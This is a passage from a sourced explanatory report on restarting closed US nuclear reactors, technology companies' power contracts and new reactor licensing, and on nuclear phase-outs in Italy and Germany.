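These sums total $3.1 billion, although taxpayers lose the $1.5 billion loan only if Holtec fails to repay it. UA.News' *US regulator warns Holtec over problems at Palisades nuclear plant* gives a lower total of about $2.2 billion. That figure would match the loan, the state's money and a separate $400 million federal award for new small reactors at the site, excluding the subsidy to the co-operatives.

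### Restoring the licence and repairing the plant

When the owner of an American reactor certifies that it has shut the reactor for good and removed the fuel, its licence no longer allows it to load fuel or produce power. The NRC had no established procedure for reversing this. In February 2023 Holtec proposed combining an exemption from the rule with changes to the licence. The changes restored the technical limits for running the reactor, the emergency plan and the quality assurance programme, and transferred authority from Holtec's decommissioning company to an operating company.

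The NRC set up a special panel for the project and wrote a new inspection programme for restarts. According to the NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant*, the agency approved the main package on July 24, 2025, almost two and a half years after Holtec's first submission. Holtec still had to show inspectors that the plant was fit to run.

The worst problem was in the steam generators. Palisades is a pressurised water reactor, which keeps the water flowing through its core under enough pressure to stop it from boiling. This hot water then passes through thousands of thin metal tubes in the steam generators and boils a separate supply of water outside them, making the steam that drives the turbine. The water from the core is radioactive, and a cracked tube can let it leak into the clean water and steam.

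Inspectors found cracks in about 1,400 tubes. An owner can plug a damaged tube at both ends, but this leaves less surface for transferring heat. The owner can instead slide a metal sleeve inside the tube to bridge the crack, so that water can still flow through. Holtec applied to use sleeves in February 2025, and the NRC approved the request on October 30. Under Holtec's original schedule, Palisades should have been close to producing power by then.

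Holtec also had to repair welds in the cooling system and fittings in the lid of the reactor vessel, the steel container that holds the core. The NRC was still reviewing some of that work in the spring of 2026. Between August 2025 and February 2026, Holtec asked three times for exemptions from federal rules on working hours. In early July 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters final stage of work before restart* (2026), Holtec announced the end of the last major projects and moved on to routine maintenance, testing and inspection.

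### The tipped fuel assembly

A nuclear reactor's fuel comes in assemblies, long bundles of metal rods filled with uranium. A crane-like machine lowers them into the core one at a time, and Palisades needs 204. Workers began loading them at the end of August 2026. On August 30 one assembly tilted 30 degrees after the machine set it down and let go. Loading stopped, and the NRC said no radiation had escaped.

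Holtec told the NRC that its usual machine could not retrieve the assembly and proposed a purpose-built device with a canister. Nearby residents called the method untested and unsafe, according to Michigan Public's *Fuel loading to resume at Palisades after workers remove damaged fuel assembly*. Workers normally keep spent fuel underwater when moving it out of a reactor, because the water blocks the radiation. Holtec replied that the canister would give enough protection, and the NRC approved the plan in October. Workers then removed the assembly without a spill. When Holtec announced the removal, neither the company nor the NRC had established why the assembly had tipped.

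Holtec designed, built and delivered the retrieval device in two weeks, which is impressive. But it needed the device because something had gone wrong in a routine operation that other American plants perform every time they refuel.

### From cold shutdown to the grid

By November 30, 2026, workers at Palisades had loaded all 204 fuel assemblies and bolted the lid onto the reactor vessel. World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026) reports that the plant had entered cold shutdown, in which the cooling water is at atmospheric pressure and below 93°C. At this stage the reactor has its fuel in place and is ready for the tests that come before heating.

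After those tests, the operators will bring the cooling water to its normal temperature and pressure. They can do this without any nuclear reaction because the large pumps that circulate the water also heat it.

The next step is first criticality, the start of a chain reaction that sustains itself. When a uranium atom splits, it releases two or three neutrons, and each of these may split another atom, escape from the core or be absorbed. Physicists describe the balance with the number *k*:

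*k* = fissions in one generation / fissions in the generation before

If *k* is less than 1, the reaction dies away. If *k* is exactly 1, the reaction continues at a steady rate, and the reactor is critical. Palisades has 45 control rods that absorb neutrons and keep *k* below 1 while they are in the core. To start the reactor, operators withdraw the rods and reduce the amount of boron, another neutron absorber, in the water until *k* reaches 1. They raise *k* slightly above 1 to increase the power, then return it to 1 to hold the power steady.

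A reactor that has just gone critical produces very little heat. The operators must raise its power until it makes enough steam to spin the turbine at full speed, match the generator's alternating current to the grid's, and connect the generator to the grid. They then increase output in stages, testing the plant at each one. By November 30, the operators at Palisades had taken none of these steps, and the plant had produced no electricity.

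Holtec's schedule has slipped by more than a year:

| Target for restarting Palisades | Who gave it | Outcome by November 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Holtec | Missed: Holtec was still waiting for permission to repair the steam generators |
| End of November 2026 | Energy Secretary Chris Wright, as a hope | Missed: the reactor was in cold shutdown |
| End of 2026 | Wright, as a prediction | Still open |
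| March 1, 2027 | Holtec's contract to sell power | Still open |

Wright gave his dates when he toured the plant on October 29, according to Arney (2026), in *U.S. Energy Secretary says Palisades will restart by end of 2026*. Holtec no longer gives a date. The NRC had granted the main licence changes by the summer of 2025, and the delay since then seems to have come mostly from the plant's condition and the fuel-loading accident.

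### The safety dispute

Holtec's opponents argue that a company without operating experience is reviving an old plant and making too many mistakes. They can cite several incidents, including one in 2025 in which a worker fell into the water-filled reactor cavity and swallowed some of the water. His injuries were minor and he returned to work the next day.

On two days in February 2026, sensors at Palisades detected raised levels of airborne radiation in a work area. Michigan Public's *Federal inspectors say Palisades failed to follow regulations on radiation exposure* (2026) reports that staff took only some of the required precautions and did not alert the radiation protection manager. Monitors on the workers' lapels also gave high readings, which the plant attributed to contaminated samples without checking properly. The NRC found two violations of "very low safety significance" and imposed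 no penalty. Holtec admitted its performance had fallen short and said no worker had come close to the federal dose limit.

That summer nine of 15 candidates failed the exam for a reactor operator's licence. Gundersen says that licensed operators failed, but UA.News describes it as the initial licensing exam, so the nine were still trainees. The result is a poor sign for the training programme, though the exam also kept unqualified people from operating the reactor.

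Inspectors visited Palisades between July and September 2026 because the NRC had received signs of trouble. The NRC's *Safety-Conscious Work Environment Issue of Concern Follow-up Inspection Report* (2026) concludes that most staff felt free to raise safety concerns, but that a "chilled work environment" existed in the supply chain and quality assurance departments. Employees in those departments hesitated to use every available channel because they feared retaliation. Managers had received earlier warnings, but their response had not solved the problem.

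The NRC found no violations in this inspection. It argues that independent checks and supervision elsewhere in the plant protect safety, and it remains confident that the problem will not harm the restart. Gundersen finds it "ironic" that the agency let Holtec resume loading fuel in the same period. In The National's *Palisades nuclear reactor restart continues despite work environment safety findings* (2026), Kevin Kamps of the campaign group Don't Waste Michigan warns of a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima beside a source of drinking water for more than 40 million people.

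Kamps doesn't estimate how likely such an accident is, and nothing the inspectors found comes close to showing that one is probable. Chernobyl is also a weak comparison because its reactor lacked the heavy containment building that Palisades has. Some neighbours blame the plant for past illness. Karen Davis, who lives a few hundred yards from its boundary, told The Nation it caused her family's thyroid tumours, but a few cases in one family cannot establish a cause.

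Still, the finding about fear deserves more weight than the NRC's reassurance suggests, because the restart depends on new parts and extensive repairs. The supply chain department buys the parts, and quality assurance staff check that parts and work meet the required standard. If these employees keep quiet about a defect, the other safeguards have to catch it.

Holtec has responded with staff meetings, posters, messages from senior managers and an independent team to interview workers. The team will conduct interviews in December, report in January and follow up in February, according to Michigan Public's *Palisades submits plan to encourage workers to report safety concerns*. If the reactor restarts by the end of 2026, as Wright predicts, it will be running before the team reports.

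### Microsoft's reactor and Google's reactor

Constellation, formerly Exelon's power-generation business, owns Three Mile Island Unit 1 and has renamed it the Crane Clean Energy Center. The reactor can produce 835 megawatts. Constellation expects to spend $1.6 billion on the restart and has a $1 billion loan from the Department of Energy. Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers* names Microsoft as the main customer, under a 20-year contract.

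Constellation aims to restart the Crane reactor in 2027 and says it is ahead of schedule. In September 2026 the NRC completed its environmental review and found that a restart would have no significant impact. World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026) lists an exemption and three licence changes that Constellation has requested, much as Holtec did at Palisades. Constellation cannot load fuel without the NRC's approval.

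PJM, the regional grid operator, was willing to reconnect the reactor in 2027 but warned that it might not finish the upgrades needed to carry the reactor's full output until after 2030. Constellation therefore asked to transfer 760 megawatts of grid rights from two old units at its Eddystone power station. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees electricity transmission between states, agreed in June 2026. World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026) quotes the commission as saying only that this could "potentially increase" how much power the reactor can deliver before the upgrades are finished.

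Duane Arnold is smaller, at 615 megawatts, and further from running. NextEra still owns it and plans to restart it in 2029. In September 2026 the Department of Energy agreed to lend the company up to $1.9 billion, the last financing the project needed. Google will buy most of the electricity, and a local co-operative will take about 50 megawatts. The plant needs extensive work, and its engineering director described the turbine controls as "all '60s technology" (Iowa Public Radio, *U.S. Department of Energy loans $1.9 billion to help restart Duane Arnold*, 2026). It also needs the regulator's approval (Stan, *US lends $1.9bn to restart Duane Arnold for Google*, 2026).

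The local argument in Iowa is more about electricity bills than about radiation. Google is planning a data centre nearby, and critics fear that it will push up prices or get priority when power is short. James Danly, the deputy energy secretary, answers that adding supply lowers rates, "all things being equal". Google will pay for the added supply, but its data centre will also add demand and leave little of the reactor's output for anyone else. The restart could still leave other customers better off than if the data centre drew its power from the existing grid.

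### Plants that still stood

The restarts were possible because the owners had not yet taken the reactors apart. Exelon never expected to use Three Mile Island again, but it had chosen to leave the plant standing and wait until 2074 to start dismantling the large components, so Constellation inherited a reactor it could refurbish. At Palisades, Entergy removed the fuel from the reactor before handing the plant over to Holtec. Holtec had planned to finish dismantling the plant by 2041, but had done only limited work when it decided to restart it instead. At Duane Arnold, the storm destroyed the cooling towers but left the reactor intact.

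The workforce was harder to preserve. Of the roughly 600 people at Palisades, about 260 were to stay for the first phase of decommissioning. The others moved to Entergy's other plants, retired or left. Duane Arnold kept a few dozen employees and lost hundreds, most of whom moved away. Restarting a plant therefore involves hiring and training people as well as repairing machines.

The plants also needed buyers for their electricity. The reactors at Three Mile Island and Duane Arnold closed because nobody would pay enough for it, and they are returning because Microsoft and Google will. Data-centre operators want large amounts of power soon, and restarting a closed reactor is faster than building a new one. Palisades's buyers are the two subsidised co-operatives, although it is often grouped with the other plants as a reactor revived for AI. Shah made his offer in early 2022, months before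 the release of ChatGPT set off the AI boom, and Biden's officials wanted the plant mainly to cut carbon emissions. President Trump's administration continued the support, for its own reasons.

The owners' investments also make little sense unless the NRC extends the plants' licences, and it has yet to decide whether to do so. The licence for Palisades expires in 2031, and those for the other two plants were due to expire in 2034. Holtec expects Palisades to run for at least 30 more years, and Microsoft's contract would outlast the old licence at Three Mile Island by more than a decade.

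| Plant | Permission | Working hardware | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades | The NRC approved the main licence changes in July 2025 | Repaired and fuelled, but not yet started | None yet; contract to sell power by March 1, 2027 |
| Three Mile Island Unit 1 | Environmental review complete; licence changes pending in September 2026 | Refurbishment under way | None yet; target 2027 |
| Duane Arnold | Approval pending in September 2026 | Renovation under way | None yet; target 2029 |

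If all three plants return, they will add about 2.25 gigawatts. Tom's Hardware roughly estimates that data centres in Michigan alone will need between 1.2 and 2.3 gigawatts around 2030.

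## Data-centre contracts and new American reactors

Few closed American reactors are still intact enough to restart, so a larger return of nuclear power depends on building new ones. American utilities almost completely stopped ordering reactors in the 1970s. Since 2024 technology companies have promised to buy thousands of megawatts of nuclear power for their data centres, but much of that power comes from plants that have been running for decades.

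### How the building stopped

Utilities ordered 256 reactors through the 1970s, according to a Congressional Research Service count cited in Energy News Beat's *Megawatts, Not Bragawatts*. They cancelled more than 100, including every one ordered after 1973, and placed no orders for about thirty years after 1978. Plants ordered earlier kept opening, so the fleet did not peak until 1990, at 112 reactors. It now has 94, and the International Atomic Energy Agency counted none under construction in the United States at the end of 2025.

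Utilities had largely stopped ordering reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Electricity use had grown by about 7 percent a year for decades, and utilities had ordered reactors expecting this to continue. Growth slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, leaving them committed to plants they did not need. High interest rates also made reactors more expensive, because a utility borrows for years before a reactor earns anything.

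The accident most affected plants still under construction. The NRC stopped issuing operating licences for about a year, then demanded changes to control rooms, safety equipment, training and emergency plans. Builders had to redo finished work while the interest on their loans mounted. Some utilities abandoned half-built reactors, and any remaining demand for new ones disappeared.

The next serious attempt was at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, where the Southern Company added two large reactors. They entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost roughly $35 billion, against an original estimate of about $14 billion. Together they supply some 2,200 megawatts, so they cost nearly $16,000 per kilowatt. The owners of a similar pair in South Carolina abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. In June 2025, Vogtle still made power companies wary of committing to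 a big reactor, according to Wade and Griffin in *Meta to buy nuclear power from Constellation as AI demand soars*.

### Did safety rules multiply the cost by ten?

AI Impacts attributes a tenfold rise in reactor construction costs to American safety oversight. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, found a rise of that size between the cheapest reactors of the late 1960s and the most expensive ones finished after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. They also found that costs were climbing steeply before the accident. It is harder to determine how much of the increase came from regulation.

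*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes more than half of the increase in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs, such as supervising labour, rather than reactor hardware. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. At recent plants, workers were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected.

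These findings weaken the tenfold claim but do not settle the argument, because regulation can raise soft costs. If a rule changes halfway through construction, engineers redraw the plans, crews wait, and the owner pays for more supervisors and inspectors. Bad management can add the same costs, and wage records don't show which of the two made the extra staff necessary.

The industry also made it difficult to learn from one plant to the next. Ross Ridenoure, a veteran nuclear executive, told Energy News Beat that "everybody wanted their own custom nuclear power plant". He was describing problems with maintenance and operations, but a builder who never repeats a design also has little chance to learn to build it more cheaply. The builders at Vogtle used a standard design that the NRC had already approved, but still had severe trouble with labour, suppliers and unfinished engineering.

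Regulation was probably a large cause of the American slump, but it does not explain the whole tenfold rise. Utilities would have cancelled many reactors anyway once demand slowed, so the slump counts only partly as restraint.

### What a power purchase agreement does

Existing American reactors generate electricity for about $36 per megawatt-hour on average, according to industry figures in Energy News Beat. The investment bank Lazard estimates that electricity from a new reactor costs $175 to $255. Most of the difference is the cost of construction, which the owner must pay before selling any electricity.

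A reactor owner who relies on the daily electricity market cannot know what prices will be in fifteen years, so lenders either charge more interest or refuse to lend. A power purchase agreement is a long-term contract in which a customer promises to buy a plant's electricity on agreed terms. If the customer is as rich as Google, lenders can treat the future payments as fairly safe.

The effect on cost can be large. If an owner borrows an amount *I* at interest rate *r* and repays it in equal instalments over *n* years, each year's payment is

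*A* = *I* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

Repaying $1 billion borrowed over 20 years costs about $102 million a year at 8 percent interest and $134 million at 12 percent. If a contract leads lenders to accept the lower rate, the annual payment falls by almost a quarter.

A power purchase agreement usually pays only for electricity that the plant delivers. It protects the owner against low prices but does little to protect them if the reactor takes seven extra years to build. These agreements are therefore better suited to existing plants, or plants that need only an upgrade, than to a first-of-a-kind reactor.

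### Three kinds of deal

Technology companies have bought existing output, uprates and power from reactors that nobody has built yet. (Microsoft's and Google's contracts for closed reactors fall between these groups, since the plants are old but their electricity will be additional.)

The simplest option is to buy power from existing reactors. In June 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, signed a 20-year contract for the Clinton plant in Illinois, starting in mid-2027. The reactor can already generate 1,092 megawatts. The deal includes a 30-megawatt increase in capacity, according to Fox Business' *Meta signs 20-year nuclear power deal with Constellation*. Amazon agreed the same month to buy up to 1,920 megawatts from the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania. In January 2026 Meta contracted for about 2,176 megawatts from two Ohio plants owned by the power company Vistra.

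These contracts can still matter if they keep a plant open. Clinton's former owner threatened to close it in 2017 and dropped the threat only when Illinois granted a ten-year subsidy, which ends in 2027. Meta's energy chief told Wade and Griffin that it "was not clear who would buy electricity" from Clinton afterwards. The argument that such contracts keep plants open has weakened as the power shortage has grown, because an owner is unlikely to close a working reactor when electricity is scarce and expensive.

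Uprates do add capacity. An owner can run the reactor at higher heat output, with the NRC's approval, or install better turbines that get more electricity from the same heat. Vistra plans to add 433 megawatts at three plants with Meta's support, and in October 2026 the Department of Energy offered it a loan of up to $4.2 billion but has not yet committed the money. NRC planning lists show Vistra applying for the larger uprates only between 2029 and 2032, according to The Vanguard USA's *Google backs 890 MW nuclear uprates, DOE offers Vistra $4.2B*.

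### The Google and Constellation agreement

On October 6, 2026, Google and Constellation Energy, the largest American nuclear operator, announced a deal for 3,590 megawatts. Reuters' *Google signs massive 3.6-GW power deal with Constellation Energy in US* sets out its two parts:

| | Uprates | Existing supply |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 890 MW | 2,700 MW |
| Length of contract | 20 years | 15 years |
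| Source | 11 nuclear reactors in Illinois, Pennsylvania and New Jersey | No particular plant |
| New capacity | 890 MW | None |

A quarter of the headline figure is new capacity. The other 2,700 megawatts may not all be nuclear, because Constellation also owns a large fleet of gas plants. Google says this part gives plants that are already operating long-term revenue certainty.

The new quarter equals most of a large reactor's output. Constellation will spend more than $4.3 billion on turbines, steam generators and digital controls, or about $4,800 per kilowatt, less than a third of Vogtle's cost. It expects the first uprate in 2028, and all 890 megawatts should be available by the end of 2032, according to TechRadar's *Google signs billion-dollar deal to expand nuclear power capacity*.

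The companies have not published the price, but the payment formula allows a rough estimate. If the upgraded reactors run 91 percent of the time, as the American fleet did in 2025, the extra capacity will generate about 7.1 million megawatt-hours a year. Repaying $4.3 billion over 20 years would then cost about $62 per megawatt-hour at 8 percent interest and $81 at 12 percent, before fuel and running costs. Both figures are far below Lazard's range for a new reactor.

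Google had a strong reason to pay for additional supply. Prices for guaranteed capacity on the PJM grid, which covers 13 states, have risen more than elevenfold since 2024. PJM has proposed that data centres bring their own power or accept being disconnected remotely when demand peaks. In a joint release, Google and Constellation present their agreement as a direct response. But if Google's data centres draw close to 3,590 megawatts, the 890 new megawatts will cover only part of their demand.

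Google also claims to have enabled more than 1.5 gigawatts of new nuclear capacity in the United States. The 890 megawatts of uprates and the 615 megawatts of the closed Duane Arnold reactor add up to 1,505 megawatts. If those are the projects Google counts, its total includes no newly built reactor.

### Contracts for reactors that do not exist

The most ambitious agreements concern designs that have never sold electricity. In December 2024 Meta asked developers for proposals for up to 4 gigawatts of new reactors, and it had received about 50 by the following June. The companies gave these terms when they announced the main deals:

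| Buyer and developer | Announced | Size | First power | What is firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Kairos Power | October 2024 | 500 MW | 2030, with the rest by 2035 | A framework for a series of plants; in 2025 a public utility contracted for up to 50 MW from the first |
| Amazon and X-energy | October 2024 | 320 MW at first; more than 5,000 MW by 2039 | Early 2030s | An investment in X-energy and money for early work; Amazon has a right to buy the first plant's power |
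| Google and Elementl Power | May 2025 | At least 1,800 MW at three sites | No date | Early-stage capital; Google has an option to buy |
| Meta and TerraPower | January 2026 | 690 MW, with rights to 2,100 MW more | 2032 | Development money for the first two reactors |
| Meta and Oklo | January 2026 | Up to 1,200 MW | 2030 | Advance payment to support the first phase |

The projects total more than 11,000 megawatts, but the firm commitments are mostly to early development. A buyer with an option loses little if the reactor is late or expensive. The money still helps, because a developer must pay engineers and prepare a site long before a bank will lend for construction.

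A reactor developer can sign a contract long before it has a licence, as Oklo's case shows. The NRC rejected Oklo's licence application in 2022, and by August 2026 the company had not submitted another for its power reactor, according to Kaufman's *Nuclear startup Oklo splits its first atoms in test reactor*. Only two American start-ups with advanced designs, TerraPower and Kairos, were building reactors at that time.

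### The executive orders of 2025

President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power on May 23, 2025. They set a goal of raising American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. One order called for 5 gigawatts of added output from existing reactors and ten large new reactors under construction by 2030. Another required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to speed up reviews of designs that the Department of Energy or the military had already tested. A third dealt with reactors for military bases.

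Executive Order 14301 created a quicker route for test reactors. The Department of Energy can authorise a reactor for research or demonstration without an NRC licence. The order required it to approve at least three, with the goal of all three reaching criticality by July 4, 2026. The department chose 11 projects in August 2025. The companies had to pay for their own reactors, including dismantling them.

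The department's announcements confirm that four reactors achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction by the deadline and a fifth in August:

| Test reactor | Developer | First critical in 2026 | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark-0 | Antares Nuclear | June 4 | Idaho National Laboratory |
| Ward 250 | Valar Atomics | June 18 | A state-backed energy laboratory in Utah |
| Unity | Deployable Energy | June 30 | Idaho National Laboratory |
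| Critical Test Reactor | Aalo Atomics | July 4 | Idaho National Laboratory |
| Groves | Oklo | August 5 | Private land in Texas |

The Department of Energy (2026) said in its statement on the fourth reactor that it had surpassed the president's target. Whether it had depends on how one reads the order. According to The Vanguard USA's *Last Energy’s Texas pilot reactor clears DOE safety analysis* (2026), the programme's goal was three reactors outside the national laboratories. By July 4 only Valar's reactor in Utah clearly met that condition, since the other three were at the federal laboratory in Idaho. Deployable's Unity also came through a successor programme.

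Progress was still remarkably fast. Valar's site was empty nine months before its reactor went critical. Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026) counts seven new designs by late November, including two experiments at a government research centre in Nevada, and forecasts up to three more by the end of the year.

### Why a critical reactor is not a power plant

A reactor core is critical when its chain reaction continues at a steady rate, which can happen at almost any level of power. A single fission releases about 3.2 × 10^−11 joules, so a core needs about 3 × 10^10 fissions a second to produce one watt of heat. Aalo's planned power reactor will need about 10^18 fissions a second to produce 30 megawatts of heat, enough for 10 megawatts of electricity.

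The first four of these tests took place at "zero power", meaning almost no measurable output. They checked whether the core behaved as the designers' models predicted, but could not show whether the cooling system would remove the heat of a reactor at full power, or whether fuel and metal would last for years under intense radiation. The Department of Energy overstated the result when it announced that Antares's test "confirms that the reactor can operate safely". One of the main dangers in a real plant is radioactive material that keeps heating the core after shutdown, and a reactor that has run only at near-zero power contains very little of it.

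Aalo chose to test its reactor core and coolant separately. Its test reactor has a full-scale core, and a second machine with no nuclear fuel will circulate 60,000 pounds of hot liquid sodium, the planned coolant. The company then has to combine the two and connect a turbine. It hopes to produce electricity in 2027, according to POWER magazine's *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL, Fourth DOE-Authorized Advanced Reactor* (2026). Antares has already dismantled Mark-0 to make room for a successor that it wants to run at full electrical power for six months. Oklo's Groves will help to develop reactors that make medical isotopes, and is not a prototype of Oklo's power plant.

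POWER magazine's *Valar Atomic’s Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical* (2026) reports that Valar had hoped in May to reach power operation by the July 4 deadline, a step the company called "a massive leap in capability and complexity". The reactor had begun raising its power by June 18, but its initial rating is only 100 kilowatts of heat, about as much as 40 electric kettles.

Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors* defends the tests against critics who call them publicity. Past developers often tried to go straight from paper designs to full-size commercial plants, and discovered their mistakes when fixing them was most expensive. This is a good argument for building test reactors. But a test can also show that a design is bad, and a utility can't learn from it what the tenth plant will cost.

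A company must still get a licence from the NRC to sell electricity from a reactor commercially. In November 2026 the agency issued guidance to help applicants use evidence from reactors that the Department of Energy or the military had authorised, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026). The NRC aims to review a first-of-a-kind reactor in about 18 months, but it took almost 42 months to review an earlier small reactor from the company NuScale.

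### Counting the new megawatts

The NRC has already become quicker with commercial plants. In March 2026 it approved construction of TerraPower's Kemmerer reactor in Wyoming, after a technical review that took nine months less than planned. TerraPower began building on April 23. POWER magazine's *TerraPower’s Kemmerer 1 Enters Construction* (2026) reports that the 345-megawatt reactor will use liquid sodium instead of water as its coolant and has up to $2 billion of federal support. The government selected the project in 2020, before the data-centre boom.

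In September the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gave the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, permission to build a 300-megawatt reactor at Clinch River after a 14-month review (*NRC Approves Construction of Nation’s First Small Modular Reactor*, 2026). X-energy then received the year's third construction permit, for a plant of about 320 megawatts that will supply heat and power to a Dow chemical works, according to Canary Media's *Another novel nuclear project gets green light to start construction*. A permit allows construction to begin, but the owner must still decide whether to fund it.

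| What the announcements include | Megawatts | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing output under the contracts described above | About 7,900 | Already running; some of Google's share may be gas |
| Restarted reactors | About 2,250 | Financed and under repair; none producing yet |
| Uprates for Google and Meta | About 1,350 | Planned; first due in 2028, and Vistra's loan is conditional |
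| New reactors with a construction permit only | About 620 | Clinch River and X-energy's plant for Dow |
| New reactors under construction | 345, or at most 395 with Kairos's first plant for the grid | No electricity yet |
| Test reactors | 0 | No commercial electricity |

Only 345 to 395 megawatts of new reactor capacity is both financed and under construction. That is about a third of one Vogtle unit and 0.4 percent of America's present nuclear capacity. The restarts, the uprates and the two permitted plants would bring the total to about 4,600 megawatts, or almost 5 percent of present capacity, if every project succeeds. The president's goal for 2050 requires adding roughly 300,000 megawatts.

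A low figure is normal early in a building programme, and three construction permits in one year are a real change after decades with hardly any. But so far the contracts have supported old reactors more than new ones. TerraPower expects to finish construction at Kemmerer by the end of February 2031, according to POWER magazine's *A Historic First*, and will then need a separate licence to run the plant.

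## Countries that voted to leave nuclear power

In Italy, Germany, Belgium and Taiwan, voters or governments decided to end nuclear power while reactors were still running. These decisions to close existing plants and build no more, known as phase-outs, are much clearer cases of restraint than the closures of the American plants now being restarted, which shut because they could not sell their electricity at a profit. Japan never adopted a phase-out, but all its reactors stopped after the Fukushima accident of March 2011, and most stayed off for more than a decade.

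| Country | Decision | Reactors affected | How long it held | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Referendums in 1987 and 2011 | Three working reactors and all planned ones | 39 years | New framework law, no reactor authorised |
| Germany | Laws of 2002 and 2011 | All 17 that were in service before Fukushima | 15 years since 2011, and continuing | No return |
| Belgium | Law of 2003 | Five of seven closed | 22 years | Law repealed, two reactors running |
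| Japan | No law; shutdown after Fukushima | All 54 | Four years until lasting restarts began | 15 restarted |
| Taiwan | Government policy from 2016 | All six | About nine years | Restart plan approved, no operating licence |

### Italy

Italy had built four nuclear plants, one of them already closed, when the Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded in April 1986. In November 1987 Italians voted on whether to repeal three laws that supported the nuclear programme. One let the state choose a site when local councils would not, and another provided payments to towns that accepted a plant. More than 70 percent voted for repeal each time. Although none of the votes was about closing a reactor, politicians took the results as a rejection of nuclear power and closed the remaining plants by 1990.

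Silvio Berlusconi's government later planned new reactors, but a second referendum stopped the plan in June 2011, three months after Fukushima. About 94 percent of those who voted were against it.

Italy's parliament has now reversed course. The lower house passed a framework law in June 2026 by 155 votes to 86, and the Senate gave final approval on September 23 by 81 to 51. ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026) lists the government's reasons: rising demand for electricity, climate targets, and the dependence on imported energy that Russia's invasion of Ukraine exposed. Public opinion has also shifted. About 55 percent of Italians in a June survey supported new kinds of nuclear plant, with the strongest support among people too young to remember Chernobyl.

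Italy's framework law gives the government 12 months to write rules on licensing, safety, waste and sites, but it does not authorise any reactor. The energy minister, Gilberto Pichetto Fratin, promised the rules by Christmas and said the first reactors could run in 2034 or 2035, according to *Italian lawmakers approve framework law on nuclear energy* (Cakirtekin, 2026).

The government wants small modular reactors, which manufacturers would build largely in factories, instead of the large reactors of the past. Industry estimates put a 300-megawatt unit at €3 billion to €6 billion, or about $12,000 to $23,000 per kilowatt. The midpoint is higher than the per-kilowatt cost of the Vogtle reactors in Georgia. Michele Governatori of the Italian think tank ECCO welcomes the law but expects it to show how few private investors are interested.

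Italy gave up nuclear plants but is still one of Europe's largest consumers of power from reactors in neighbouring countries. These imports made it easier for Italy to go without its own plants for 39 years, so it is a weaker precedent for any technology whose benefits a country cannot import.

### Germany's changes of course

German reactors once supplied up to 30 percent of the country's electricity. In 2000 Gerhard Schröder's government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the power companies to close them gradually, and a law followed in 2002. Angela Merkel's conservative-led government extended the reactors' operating lives in 2010. After the Fukushima accident months later, she reversed that decision and set a final deadline of the end of 2022.

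Germany permanently closed eight reactors in 2011 and six more by the end of 2021. It kept the last three running for a few extra months because of the energy crisis that followed the invasion of Ukraine. It shut them down in April 2023, completing its phase-out during the same crisis that led Belgium to keep two of its reactors.

In March 2026 European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called Europe's turn away from nuclear power a strategic mistake. El Periódico's *Merz defiende que el adiós de Alemania a la energía nuclear* (2026) reports that Chancellor Friedrich Merz said he agreed with her but called Germany's exit "irreversible". He could have meant that the plants are beyond repair, that the law forbids a return or that he lacks the votes.

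### Could Germany restart its reactors?

German law requires owners to dismantle a closed plant without delay, whereas the owner of Three Mile Island could leave its reactor standing. In an undated paper opposing restarts, the environment ministry, BMUV, explains that crews generally work from the inside out and remove the most radioactive parts first. At Isar 2 in Bavaria, one of the last three reactors to close, crews have already removed steam pipes to the turbine and all four main pumps that drove water through the core.

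The reactor vessel is much harder to replace than pumps and pipes, which owners can buy new. In January 2024 the operator PreussenElektra applied to dismantle the vessel at its Grohnde plant. The authorities decided that this step needed no environmental impact assessment, according to a June 2025 notice on UVP-Verbund (2025), a German portal for such decisions.

Restarting the plants would also be legally difficult. Renneberg (2025), in an opinion that an anti-nuclear campaign group published, points out that the last three plants lost their legal right to generate power on April 16, 2023. A parliamentary vote alone could not return them to service, because each would first need a valid licence. Parliament could change the licensing law, but someone would still have to show that a partly dismantled plant was safe. Restoring the licence was slow even at Palisades, which was still intact.

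Many of the staff have gone too. Isar 2 had about 220 full-time employees left, according to the Bavarian government's answer to the state parliament, published by the Social Democratic group there, BayernSPD. That is well under half as many as the much smaller Palisades plant had when it closed.

A group of former plant managers nevertheless asked Merz in June 2026 to restart reactors. According to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026), they argue that restarts would lower industrial electricity prices, make supply more secure and preserve German expertise. They want the government to halt dismantling, amend the Atomic Energy Act, simplify new permits and create incentives to invest. They concede that the present operators have no interest in running reactors again, but they blame current rules and say other investors would come forward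 if the law changed.

The managers rely on a report by the consultancy Radiant Energy Group and Nuklearia, a German pro-nuclear association. It concludes that owners could modernise up to 14 reactors without subsidies. Only nine German reactors closed after 2011, so the 14 must include some that have been shut for 15 years or more. The report assumes that dismantling stops in January 2027.

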